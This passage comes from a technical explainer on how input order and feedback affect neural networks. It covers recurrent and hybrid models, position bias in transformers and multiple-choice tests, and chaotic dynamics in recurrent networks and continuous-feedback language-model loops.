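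**Reading the input twice.** If a prompt contains list A, list B, list A and list B again, the network meets both orders. It can keep whichever list is shorter and check the other against it. Arora and colleagues tried the same idea with existing language models, repeating the document and the question before asking for an answer. Three of the models had 1.3 billion parameters each and the same training data. Their average accuracy on six sets of questions was:

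| Model | Input once | Input twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (recurrent) | 34.7% | 46.5% |
| Based (mainly recurrent) | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% |

The average gain from repetition was 11.0 points across 16 models. The paper describes all 16 as recurrent, but its results average 11.0 only if they include two transformers, which gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. The other 14 gained 11.3 on average. A transformer doesn't have to compress the text into a fixed-size state, so limited memory probably isn't the main reason repetition helps. Repetition may also help both kinds of model because, on a first left-to-right reading, they process the document before reaching the question.

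Repeating the input doesn't always help. The largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, fell from 66.2% to 63.9% on trivia questions when the input was repeated. Repetition also doubles the amount of text to process, although this matters less for recurrent models because they process long prompts quickly. At 32,768 tokens, Based's recurrent operation took 9 milliseconds to process the prompt twice, while ordinary attention took 108 milliseconds to process it once.

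### Recurrent layers in current models

Recurrent layers are now common in large open models, usually alongside attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that fixed-size states make models worse at recalling details, and that enlarging the state brings diminishing returns. Developers therefore build hybrids, in which most layers are recurrent and the rest use attention to look up individual earlier tokens.

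| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 |

The figures for Qwen3.8-27B come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that released it in August 2026. It became the most-liked model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). The counts for the two Kimi models, the second of which came out in November, come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. NVIDIA's Nemotron models and some others use Mamba-2 layers, while Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet and Kimi uses a variant of it.

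According to Qwen3.8-27B's published dimensions, its recurrent layers store a total of about 38 million numbers, however long the text is. Its attention layers store 32,768 numbers for every token, so they hold more than the recurrent layers after about 1,150 tokens. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, the attention layers store 8.6 billion numbers.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what attention layers and recurrent layers each contribute. They gave two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, a text to read, then erased either the attention record or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up an item in a list or small dictionary when they had only the attention record, but their accuracy fell to zero when they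 had only the recurrent state.

Instructions about style gave the opposite result. A model given an instruction to answer in a particular language kept 70% to 80% of its usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, but about 1% with only the attention record. In one example, a model with only the attention record responded in English that it was supposed to answer in French.

Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might explain some of these failures. The researchers therefore also combined the attention record from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used facts from the first text and the language of the second.

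The recurrent state evidently kept the gist of a text but lost the exact words. After reading a list of words such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", a model whose only memory of the text was that state wrongly answered that "sleep" was on the list.

These results suggest that order effects due to limited memory should be weaker in hybrids than in purely recurrent models, at least for facts that attention can look up. The position of an instruction about language or style might still matter, because the instruction acts mainly through the recurrent state. But Afendulev and colleagues didn't vary the order of the text, so their experiment can't show how large either effect is. Attention also has order effects.

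### When order should matter

A language model needs some sensitivity to word order to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Kimi K3 relies particularly on its recurrent layers for this. Most transformers add explicit information about each token's position, but Raschka notes that K3 doesn't do this in any layer. It therefore has to get word order from the recurrent layers and from the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

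Nobody can tell from the arithmetic alone whether an order effect is a fault. In the restaurant example, if the restaurant changed chefs between the two reviews, the later one should count for more, and the network is right to reach opposite verdicts when the order is reversed. But if two customers posted their reviews on the same evening, the order is accidental and shouldn't affect the verdict. Similarly, leaving 17.6 in the memory is sensible if the price rose from 10 to 20, but a mistake if the two numbers are independent estimates of the same price.

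Order sensitivity is unwanted when a careful reader would answer a question the same way after the input is reordered. In a prompt containing five job applications, the order of the words within each application carries meaning, but the order of the applications usually doesn't. The order of the applications matters if the user asks which one they listed first, but not if they ask which applicant has the most experience.

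### Networks that ignore order

Developers can prevent unwanted sensitivity to order by making a network permutation-invariant, so that reordering its inputs can't change its output, apart from rounding. The simplest way is to process each item separately and add up the results. Vinyals and colleagues mention the "bag of words", which represents a sentence by a sum over its words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation. Summing also compresses any number of items into a representation of fixed size, which Vinyals and colleagues think is unlikely to work well for large sets.

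The order-invariant reader from the sorting experiment avoids a fixed-size memory by storing every item and using attention to read them all. As the number of items grows, it needs more memory, and each read takes more computation.

A developer can also run an ordinary recurrent network on every possible order of the inputs and average the results. For the two reviews, the average of −0.55 and 0.55 is 0, a balanced verdict. Five items would need 120 runs, which may be feasible, but the number soon becomes impractical as items are added. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation, but the result still depends somewhat on order.

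A permutation-invariant network can still use order if the developer supplies it as data. Vinyals and colleagues point out that "I like cats" can become a set of pairs, (I, 1), (like, 2) and (cats, 3), which hold the same information in any order. For the job applications, a developer could number the words within each application and leave the applications unnumbered. The network could then use the word order within each application, but the order of the applications wouldn't affect its output.

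A developer can safely remove the order of inputs only if they know in advance which order matters. A hiring system can have a separate field for each application, but a chatbot receives one continuous text in which a user may paste a recipe, a list of names and a question. If the developer removes the order of the names, the chatbot may make an error when a user asks about the third name on the list.

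### Predicting the effect of a new order

Ten different items have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. Testing every order of a single set of ten items, at one order per second, would take exactly 42 days. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

A recurrent network can be highly sensitive to input order and still be easy to predict, even when there are many possible orders. In the restaurant network, the old memory contributes between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step, while the new review contributes 1 or −1, so the final verdict always has the same sign as the last review. Ten reviews can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but the last review alone is enough to tell whether the verdict is positive or negative.

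A large recurrent network has millions of numbers in its memory and gates that respond to the text, and nobody has a comparably simple rule for how order affects it. A developer can instead test a random sample of orders. If a model chooses the same applicant in 300 random orders, it probably chooses someone else in fewer than 1% of all orders. With ten applicants, 1% is still about 36,000 orders, and a person who controls the order could search for one that favours a particular applicant.

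## Order effects in transformers

Because attention can look up each earlier token directly, a transformer avoids the order effects that come from limited memory, but it has others.

### How attention loses order and gets it back

Attention alone treats a text as an unordered collection of words. In an attention layer, the program computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each token's key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The token's new representation is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the question mark in "dog bites man?" has a score of 2 for "bites", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "man", and its weight on itself is 0. The other weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In "man bites dog?" the program adds the same three terms in a different order, so the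 result is the same apart from rounding.

Developers therefore add position encodings. One kind lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. If the penalty is 0.5 per token, and two tokens with equal scores before the penalty are 1 and 5 tokens back, the nearer one gets 88% of their combined weight. Rotary encoding, which is more common, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. With a rotation of 10 degrees per token, a query and key that match perfectly before rotation score 0.87 at a distance of 3 and 0.50 at a distance of 6. Real models use many angles at once, including some very small ones.

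Causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, also makes a transformer's output depend on token order. Suppose three tokens have no position encodings and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's representation. In the second layer, the last token again draws equally on all three positions, but the second and third already contain some of the first token, so the first contributes more than either of the others.

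| Share of the last token's representation | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

A residual connection carries a token's own representation past the attention step, here at half weight. This restores the last token's influence and leaves the middle token with the least. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without residual connections, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

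### Generation as a loop

A transformer also writes in a loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The growing text serves as the hidden state, and nothing drops out of it until the model reaches its length limit. Suppose a user asks which of two applicants is better, and the order of their names changes the opening of the answer from "Applicant A" to "Applicant B". The model then writes its whole justification with "Applicant B" already in the input.

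### Swapping answer options

In 2023, researchers found that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests could greatly change a model's accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) gives their reported range as roughly 13% to 75%, while *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives the upper end as 85%.

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the problem persisted in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then among OpenAI's most widely used models. The researchers ran five tasks with the input in its published order and again with it shuffled, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the results without examples as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

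| Task | What they reordered | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 sentences | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Which answer would a person prefer? | 2 answers | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Which passage answers the query? | 10 passages | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| General knowledge | 4 options | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Medical knowledge | 4 options | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

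Performance tended to drop more on longer inputs. Adding solved examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. For example, it increased GPT-4o mini's drop on preferred answers to 0.07.

Shuffling almost always lowered the scores, which is odd because a new order should help about as often as it hurts if nothing is special about the published one. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models work better with certain patterns of order or, in some cases, were trained on the test itself. For the passages, there may be a simpler reason. Some queries came with fewer than ten passages, which left blanks at the end of the list. In one prompt, shuffling moved these blanks to places 2 and 7, leaving gaps in the numbered list.

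The study reports no repeat runs in the same order, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. This matters most for its opening example, in which GPT-4o mini answered that a son who builds Lego castles was smarter than a daughter who designs Lego gardens, then chose the daughter when the researchers swapped the options. They asked only once in each order, through the ChatGPT website, and a model that picked at random would also give two different answers half the time.

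Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They took about 14,000 general-knowledge questions and put the correct answer at A in all of them, then at B, then C, then D, with random sampling off. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position.

| Model | Answers directly | Answers directly after five examples | Reasons step by step |
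|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, which holds when they are compared with the smallest model. But DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap more consistently than size did, but GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

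Many answers can change even when accuracy barely does. The Korean model in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* switched between answering and declining to answer on 7.8% of questions when only the position of the options changed. Its average rate of declining was still within 0.21 points of the position-neutral figure. Some recent models are steadier. In *Maya a1* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B changed its choice on 3 of 246 items when the researchers rotated the options through every position.

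The effect is smaller in stronger models but hasn't vanished. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude five options in random order. Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of its 29,580 answers and the second in 18.8%, while a model unaffected by order would choose each close to 20% of the time. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models check answers to questions about videos, and found a smaller bias in GPT-5.6 Sol than in a weak model. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose correctly in one order but not the other. In 92% of those cases its explanation identified the flaw, so it could find the flaw but didn't do so reliably in both orders.

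### Reordering examples and premises

Users often include a few solved examples in a prompt, and Wu and colleagues recount earlier findings that just shuffling these examples could make a model perform much worse. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains 25 rated texts, five for each rating from "very negative" to "very positive", in ascending, descending or shuffled order. A model that gives recent examples too much weight should rate new texts too highly after the ascending list. The position of the right answer within each example can matter too. Guan and colleagues found that when the right answer was always in the same position, the model picked up the pattern and applied it to the next question.

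The main evidence on premise order comes from *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), which found that models did best when the premises followed the steps of the solution and that performance could fall by over 30% in other orders. People also prefer that order but are much less affected. Causal masking may be one reason. Take "If it rains, the match is off. If the match is off, Ann goes home. It is raining." By the last sentence, the model has processed both rules in the order it needs them. If "It is raining" comes first and the rules are reversed, the model processes "If the match is off, Ann goes home" before it reaches the rule that rain cancels the match, and it can't revise its representation of the earlier sentence afterward. It can only combine the premises in later tokens, including those of its own written reasoning.

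### Moving a fact within a long document

Early language models often used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 documents, placing the only one that contained the answer in five different positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 2.1 points in English and at most 2.7 in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's gap ranged from 2.7 points in English to 6.2 in Arabic. With 500 questions in each language, a gap of two points may be partly due to chance.

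Accuracy on reasoning problems can depend more heavily on position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% at the end and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, went from 100% to 68%, while scores for newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu differed by no more than 4 percentage points between the two positions. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, even MiMo-v2-Flash did as well in the middle as at the end, so its failure depended on the competing problems as well as the position.

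Not every task shows a measurable drop in performance for material in the middle of the input. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) moved a rule to five places in a coding agent's instruction file and found no detectable drop in adherence when the rule was in the middle, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

### Restoring a scrambled order

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can restore scrambled characters to their original order. Their benchmark, OrderProbe, contains 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Four characters have 24 possible orders, so each expression yields 23 scrambled versions, or 81,489 inputs in all. A model must return the original expression and explain its meaning.

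Without step-by-step reasoning, the 12 models restored between 12% and 31% of the scrambled expressions. Human participants restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The models averaged only 5.7% in Korean, whose characters represent syllables and give fewer clues to meaning. Guessing among the 23 other orders would succeed about 4% of the time. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62% but lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 16% to 13%. The models often gave a plausible meaning without restoring the order. For example, the characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city" form an expression for a woman's extreme beauty, but Qwen-3-8B explained it as the destruction of a country or city.

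On OrderProbe, models did better on scrambles that left the most informative characters near their usual places. This is clearer evidence of an order effect than the models' low scores, which don't show that harmless reordering changes a model's answers. A program that ignored order could get a perfect score by looking up each set of four characters in a dictionary of idioms. The tests ended in January 2026 and included old models such as Llama 2, so they can't show what the newest models can do.

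### Architecture, training or early commitment

Researchers have proposed several causes for these effects, and more than one may be at work.

**Architecture.** *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions influenced the output of a Qwen2 network with random weights. The two ends already had much more influence than the middle, with or without rotary encoding, so training can't have caused the difference. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) predicted influence in trained models from causal masking, residual connections and position encodings. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured values than those of a theory without residual connections. But a model can still answer correctly from a fact in a position with little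 influence, as GPT-5.2 evidently does.

**Regularities in the training data.** In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, and those that had to recall only the last few items did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did worst in the middle. Architecture still mattered. A recurrent network also favoured early items, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Wu and colleagues also found that their networks favoured early items even when the training data had no such bias, but did worst in the middle only when the data favoured both ends. Their networks had no residual connections, which may be why this dip in the middle depended on the data, whereas Chowdhury found it before training.

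Neither explanation fits the results for multiple-choice options very well. In Li and colleagues' tests, most models did better when the relevant document was at either end of a set, but with multiple-choice options, accuracy was usually highest when the correct option came first.

**Early commitment.** A model that answers directly has to choose a letter in its first token. If order tips that choice, the model has no chance to reconsider, which would explain why reasoning first helped so much. However, reasoning also gives the model more computation, so the improvement doesn't prove that early commitment was the problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite effect in four small models making economic choices. On a scale where 0 means no bias, reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 0.17 to 2.63 and changed Qwen 3 8B's from 0.31 to −1.14.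 Perhaps reasoning helps when it can lead to a correct answer from either order, and otherwise just justifies the option the model already leaned towards.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) offers indirect support. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning instead of 46%. But that percentage falls as the reasoning gets longer, even if the wrong answer appears at the same token. Token 450 is 45% of the way through 1,000 tokens but only 18% of the way through 2,500. A better test would compare choices the model states before reasoning with choices it states after, using both orders of the options and reasoning of equal length.

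### When a new order changes the natural reading

"Anna married and had a child" and "Anna had a child and married" report the same two events, but most readers infer a different sequence from each. A model that changes its answer about which event came first is therefore consistent with how most people understand the sentences. Order can also carry meaning in lists. A manager who lists five applicants may have put the favourite first, and "none of the above" means something different at the top of the options.

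Zhang and colleagues also surrounded the target problem with other problems that had no solutions. The table shows the percentage solved in about 8,000 tokens of text.

| Model | Middle, among solved problems | Middle, among unsolved problems | Among unsolved problems, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 68 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98 | 64 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
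| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 90 | 44 | 100 |

Three of these models reasoned before answering, so reasoning didn't prevent the drop. But the models may have solved the wrong problem rather than lost track of the right one, since a reader given a long run of unanswered questions may well take the last as the one to answer. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers, across the kinds of surrounding text, were correct answers to another problem in the text, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate the two explanations.

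Before calling such a change an error, an experimenter has to show that the two orders mean the same thing. For logic or arithmetic, a program can check that both versions have the same solution. For ordinary text, one group of people can answer the question in one order and a second group in the other. If the groups' answers differ, the reordering has probably changed the meaning. Kang and colleagues instead needed each scramble to have exactly one correct order. Five native speakers of each language judged the expressions, and the team removed any whose characters could also form another conventional expression. Wu and colleagues avoided the question of meaning by placing two identical items in a list, marking one as correct, and swapping which position was correct. Any difference in accuracy then had to come from position.

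The experimenter also needs to know how often answers change when the order stays the same. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) sent each of 493 comparisons to the JEV model twice without changes and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so noise explains only a small part of the effect. JEV tended to favour whichever statement came second in the first study, but had almost no average preference for either position in the other because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

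## How feedback amplifies small differences

Reordering a prompt visibly changes the input. When a network feeds its output back into itself, a difference too small to notice, such as a rounding error, can also lead to a completely different result. Each step starts from what the previous step produced, so the outcome depends on whether differences grow or shrink from one step to the next.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

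Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance d_0 apart. After t steps, the distance between them is roughly

d_t = d_0 × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which they move apart. If λ is 0.1 per step, the gap grows by about 10.5% a step and doubles every seven steps. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks, and it matters less and less where the system started. The restaurant network in the discussion of input order at least halves the gap between two memories at every step, so its exponent is −0.69 or lower.

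A chaotic system involves no randomness, but it has a positive exponent, and its values stay within fixed limits without settling into a repeating cycle. The limits matter because differences can also grow exponentially in systems that are easy to forecast. If two savings accounts start a cent apart and earn the same interest, the gap between them grows every year but stays the same tiny fraction of the balance. In a chaotic system, the gap grows until it is as large as the values.

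Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state to within d_0 and can accept an error up to some tolerance. Setting d_t equal to the tolerance and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / d_0)

With λ at 0.1, an error of one ten-millionth reaches 0.1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 steps. For a tolerance of 0.1, the horizons are:

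| Exponent per step | Starting error of 10^−7 | Starting error of 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,382 steps | 2,072 steps |
| 0.1 | 138 steps | 207 steps |
| 0.69 (the logistic map) | 20 steps | 30 steps |

The horizon depends much more on the exponent than on the quality of the measurement. The formula gives only a typical horizon, because the gap's growth varies from step to step, and the formula no longer applies once the gap is large.

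### Why strongly connected networks become chaotic

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied N neurons with random connections. In their model, the input h_i to neuron i changes at the rate

−h_i + W_i1 × tanh(h_1) + … + W_iN × tanh(h_N)

with time measured in units of a neuron's own response time. The first term pulls the neuron back towards zero, and the rest add up the signals from the other neurons. Each weight W_ij is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of g/√N. The gain, g, sets the overall strength of the connections. Dividing by √N keeps the total signal about equally strong however many neurons there are.

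While activity is weak, tanh hardly changes the numbers, and the connections simply multiply certain patterns of activity. If they multiply a pattern by 0.9, the pull towards zero wins and the pattern dies away. If they multiply it by 1.1, it grows. In a large random network the largest multiplier is close to g, so all activity dies away when g is below 1, but not when g is above 1. Tanh keeps the growing patterns within limits, and they interfere with one another. Sompolinsky and colleagues calculated that in an infinitely large network the result is chaos. (The multipliers explain only why activity can't die away. Showing that it is chaotic, and not a regular rhythm, takes more mathematics.)

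Just above the threshold, the chaos is weak. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) gives the exponent there as about (g − 1)²/2, so at a gain of 1.1 an error takes roughly 2,800 response times to grow a millionfold. This gradual start depends on tanh being steepest at zero. Pazó (2024) found in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* that chaos begins abruptly if the function is less steep at zero than on either side, so that neurons respond more strongly once they are active.

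The largest exponent describes only the direction in which differences grow fastest. A network of N neurons has N exponents, and Engelken and colleagues calculated all of them. Adding neurons to an already large random network barely changed the largest exponent, so the prediction horizon didn't get noticeably shorter. But the number of directions in which differences grow rose in proportion to N, so a forecaster would have more directions to track.

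The chaotic activity also occupied fewer dimensions than 10% of the number of neurons, so a network of 1,000 neurons would explore fewer than 100 dimensions. Most conceivable patterns of activity never occur in such a network, but nobody can predict far in advance which of the possible ones will come next.

In the brain, a few connections are far stronger than the rest, a pattern that normally distributed weights don't reproduce. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, drew weights from distributions with many more extreme values. Earlier theory had predicted that an infinitely large network of this kind would be chaotic at any gain. They found that finite networks become chaotic only above a threshold gain, which falls slowly as the network grows. For one of their distributions, the threshold is inversely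 proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 1,000 neurons to a million only halves it. Above the threshold, chaos set in more gradually than with normal weights, with the Lyapunov exponent staying close to zero over a wider range of gains. The activity also had fewer dimensions.

### What inputs and training change

All these networks had random weights, and most ran without input. Useful networks have trained weights and usually receive input, and both training and input can change the exponents.

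When Engelken and colleagues fed a random network a fluctuating signal, the largest exponent fell as the signal grew stronger. With a strong enough signal the chaos disappeared, and copies of the network that started in different states converged when they received the same input. One reason is that strong input pushes neurons towards the flat ends of tanh, where small differences have little effect. Raising the input from 0 to 0.1 raises tanh by 0.0997, but raising it from 3 to 3.1 raises tanh by only about 0.0009.

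A network can also amplify small disturbances for a while without being chaotic. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, found a range of gains where this happens in networks with fluctuating internal noise. In this range, two copies of a network that experience the same noise eventually converge. A researcher who nudged a network and watched only the next few steps might therefore wrongly conclude that it was chaotic.

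Training can remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network of 200 neurons to produce a sine wave, after which its largest exponent was zero. A steady rhythm should give this value, because a copy that starts slightly ahead in the cycle stays ahead by the same amount while all other differences shrink. A zero exponent doesn't guarantee stability against larger disturbances, because a trained network can have several stable patterns and a big enough push may move it from one to another.

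Lyapunov exponents also take fairly little time to calculate in small networks. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) tracked them in LSTM networks that were learning to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. The exponents changed quickly during the first few passes through the text and then settled. Calculating them took about 4% as long as the training.

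### A language model that reads its own averages

In ordinary text generation, choosing a token removes many small differences. After "The cat sat on the", a rounding error might change the probability of "mat" from 66.5% to 66.6%, but greedy decoding feeds back "mat" either way. Some newer methods feed back something continuous instead. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds back a weighted average of the possible next tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Here the average would be about two thirds "mat", a quarter "sofa" and a tenth "roof". The rounding error slightly changes this average, and the change carries over into the next step.

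In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a simple loop of this kind in 15 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single embedding. The program then averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and replaces the old embedding with this average. The input stays the same length, and no step is random. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of "steering", a fixed push added to the model's internal activity.

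Depending on these settings, the loop either settled into a cycle or became chaotic. In one cycle, Qwen2.5-0.5B's most likely tokens spelled out "is it is it" indefinitely. At a nearby setting, a chaotic loop alternated irregularly between paragraphs that began "The question" and "The existence". Temperature produced chaos without steering in 11 of 14 models. Model size did not reliably predict how common chaos was. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic at 21% of the settings in one test, while Jones could confirm chaos in Qwen2.5-72B at only six of 1,024 settings.

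Temperature here affects how strongly the average responds to a change in the logits, since there are no random draws for it to control. For two competing tokens, the factor p(1 − p) from the discussion of rounding becomes p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the likelier token. If their logits differ by 1, this factor is 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.20 at 1, and 0.02 at 10. At low temperatures, one token has nearly all the probability, so the average hardly moves. At high temperatures, dividing by T shrinks every difference, and Jones proves that above some temperature the loop always converges to a single state. In four long tests without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9.

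A single step can't show whether a loop is chaotic. In one stable cycle of eight steps, every step stretched some differences, by factors of 1.2 to 21, but every difference shrank over the full cycle. This can happen when one step shrinks the differences that the previous step stretched. For example, if each step turns a difference of (a, b) into (b/10, 2a), the difference (1, 0) doubles in size to (0, 2) and then shrinks to (0.2, 0).

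The size of a batch affects how a chip rounds its sums. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops in Qwen2.5-0.5B twice each, changing only the layout of the batch. The most likely tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The program used 64-bit numbers, so the initial rounding differences were tiny, and the two runs of each chaotic loop diverged at about the time expected from its exponent. When the batch layout stayed the same, every loop repeated to the last bit.

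The contrast disappeared in BF16. Rounding errors in that format are so large that the internal states of nearly all loops, including periodic ones, differed noticeably within a step or two.

Whether a loop is labelled "chaotic" or "periodic" also depends on how long one watches it and whether one looks at the text or the state behind it. In one sample of 192 loops that Jones had labelled chaotic, 49 fell into a repeating cycle within 100,000 steps. Among 182 chaotic loops in another test, 65 would have seemed periodic to someone who read only the text, because their most likely token repeated in an exact cycle for all 2,000 measured steps.

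### When the differences reach an answer

Jones also tested whether such differences change the answer to a question. Two Qwen2.5 models used a short version of Soft Thinking to answer 96 two-digit additions, each one once alone and once in a batch with three others. At a temperature of 1, batching changed 56% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers. At about 1.6, it changed 55% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. At about 2.5 (10^0.4), it changed no answers in either model. By contrast, a higher temperature makes answers less repeatable in ordinary sampling.

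The models also got 90 and 96 of 96 answers right at 2.5, whereas the smaller model got only 23 right at a temperature of 1. The answers may have been stable because the loop damped rounding errors, because the models strongly favoured the right answer, or both.

A follow-up experiment with 128 new additions gives better evidence that feedback was responsible at the lower temperatures. Before every step, Jones replaced the model's stored state with the one from a reference run, so rounding errors couldn't build up. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8% in the smaller model and from 41% to zero in the larger one.

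On 256 longer problems from school mathematics, reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of the larger model's Soft Thinking answers but only 2.3% of its answers under ordinary greedy decoding. Averaging the tokens may not explain the gap, because feeding back only the most likely token in the Soft Thinking procedure still changed 17.6% of answers, which is too close to 21% to tell apart. With Soft Thinking, the model got at most 30% of the problems right, compared with 89% under ordinary decoding.

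Three reasoning models did much better on such problems, but the same change of batch altered 14.5% to 28.9% of their Soft Thinking answers and 10.2% to 21.5% of their ordinary sampled answers. Nearly all the changes came on problems where the model used up its allowance of steps or tokens. When it finished within the allowance in both runs, only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 sampled ones. The problems it finished were probably easier, so this doesn't show that a larger allowance would remove the effect. In a later run with a larger allowance, 8.6% of one model's Soft Thinking answers and 17.2% of its sampled ones still changed.

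The fixed loop differs from ordinary text generation, in which the context grows and the model reads back one chosen token at a time. Jones doesn't claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in the same sense. On 4,000 multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished after Jones adjusted for problem difficulty, so chaos in the loop didn't make ordinary answers worse.

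Other methods that reason in continuous states need their own tests. Some feed a model's hidden state straight back without first turning it into token probabilities. Recurrent-depth models apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. In one such model, Huginn, Jones found loops that settled and loops that oscillated, but no chaos. In Qwen2.5-7B, a longer memory made chaos more common. The model was chaotic at more than four fifths of the temperatures tested when it read its last 8 or 16 averages, compared with one third when it read only the latest.

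### Are networks unpredictable in principle?

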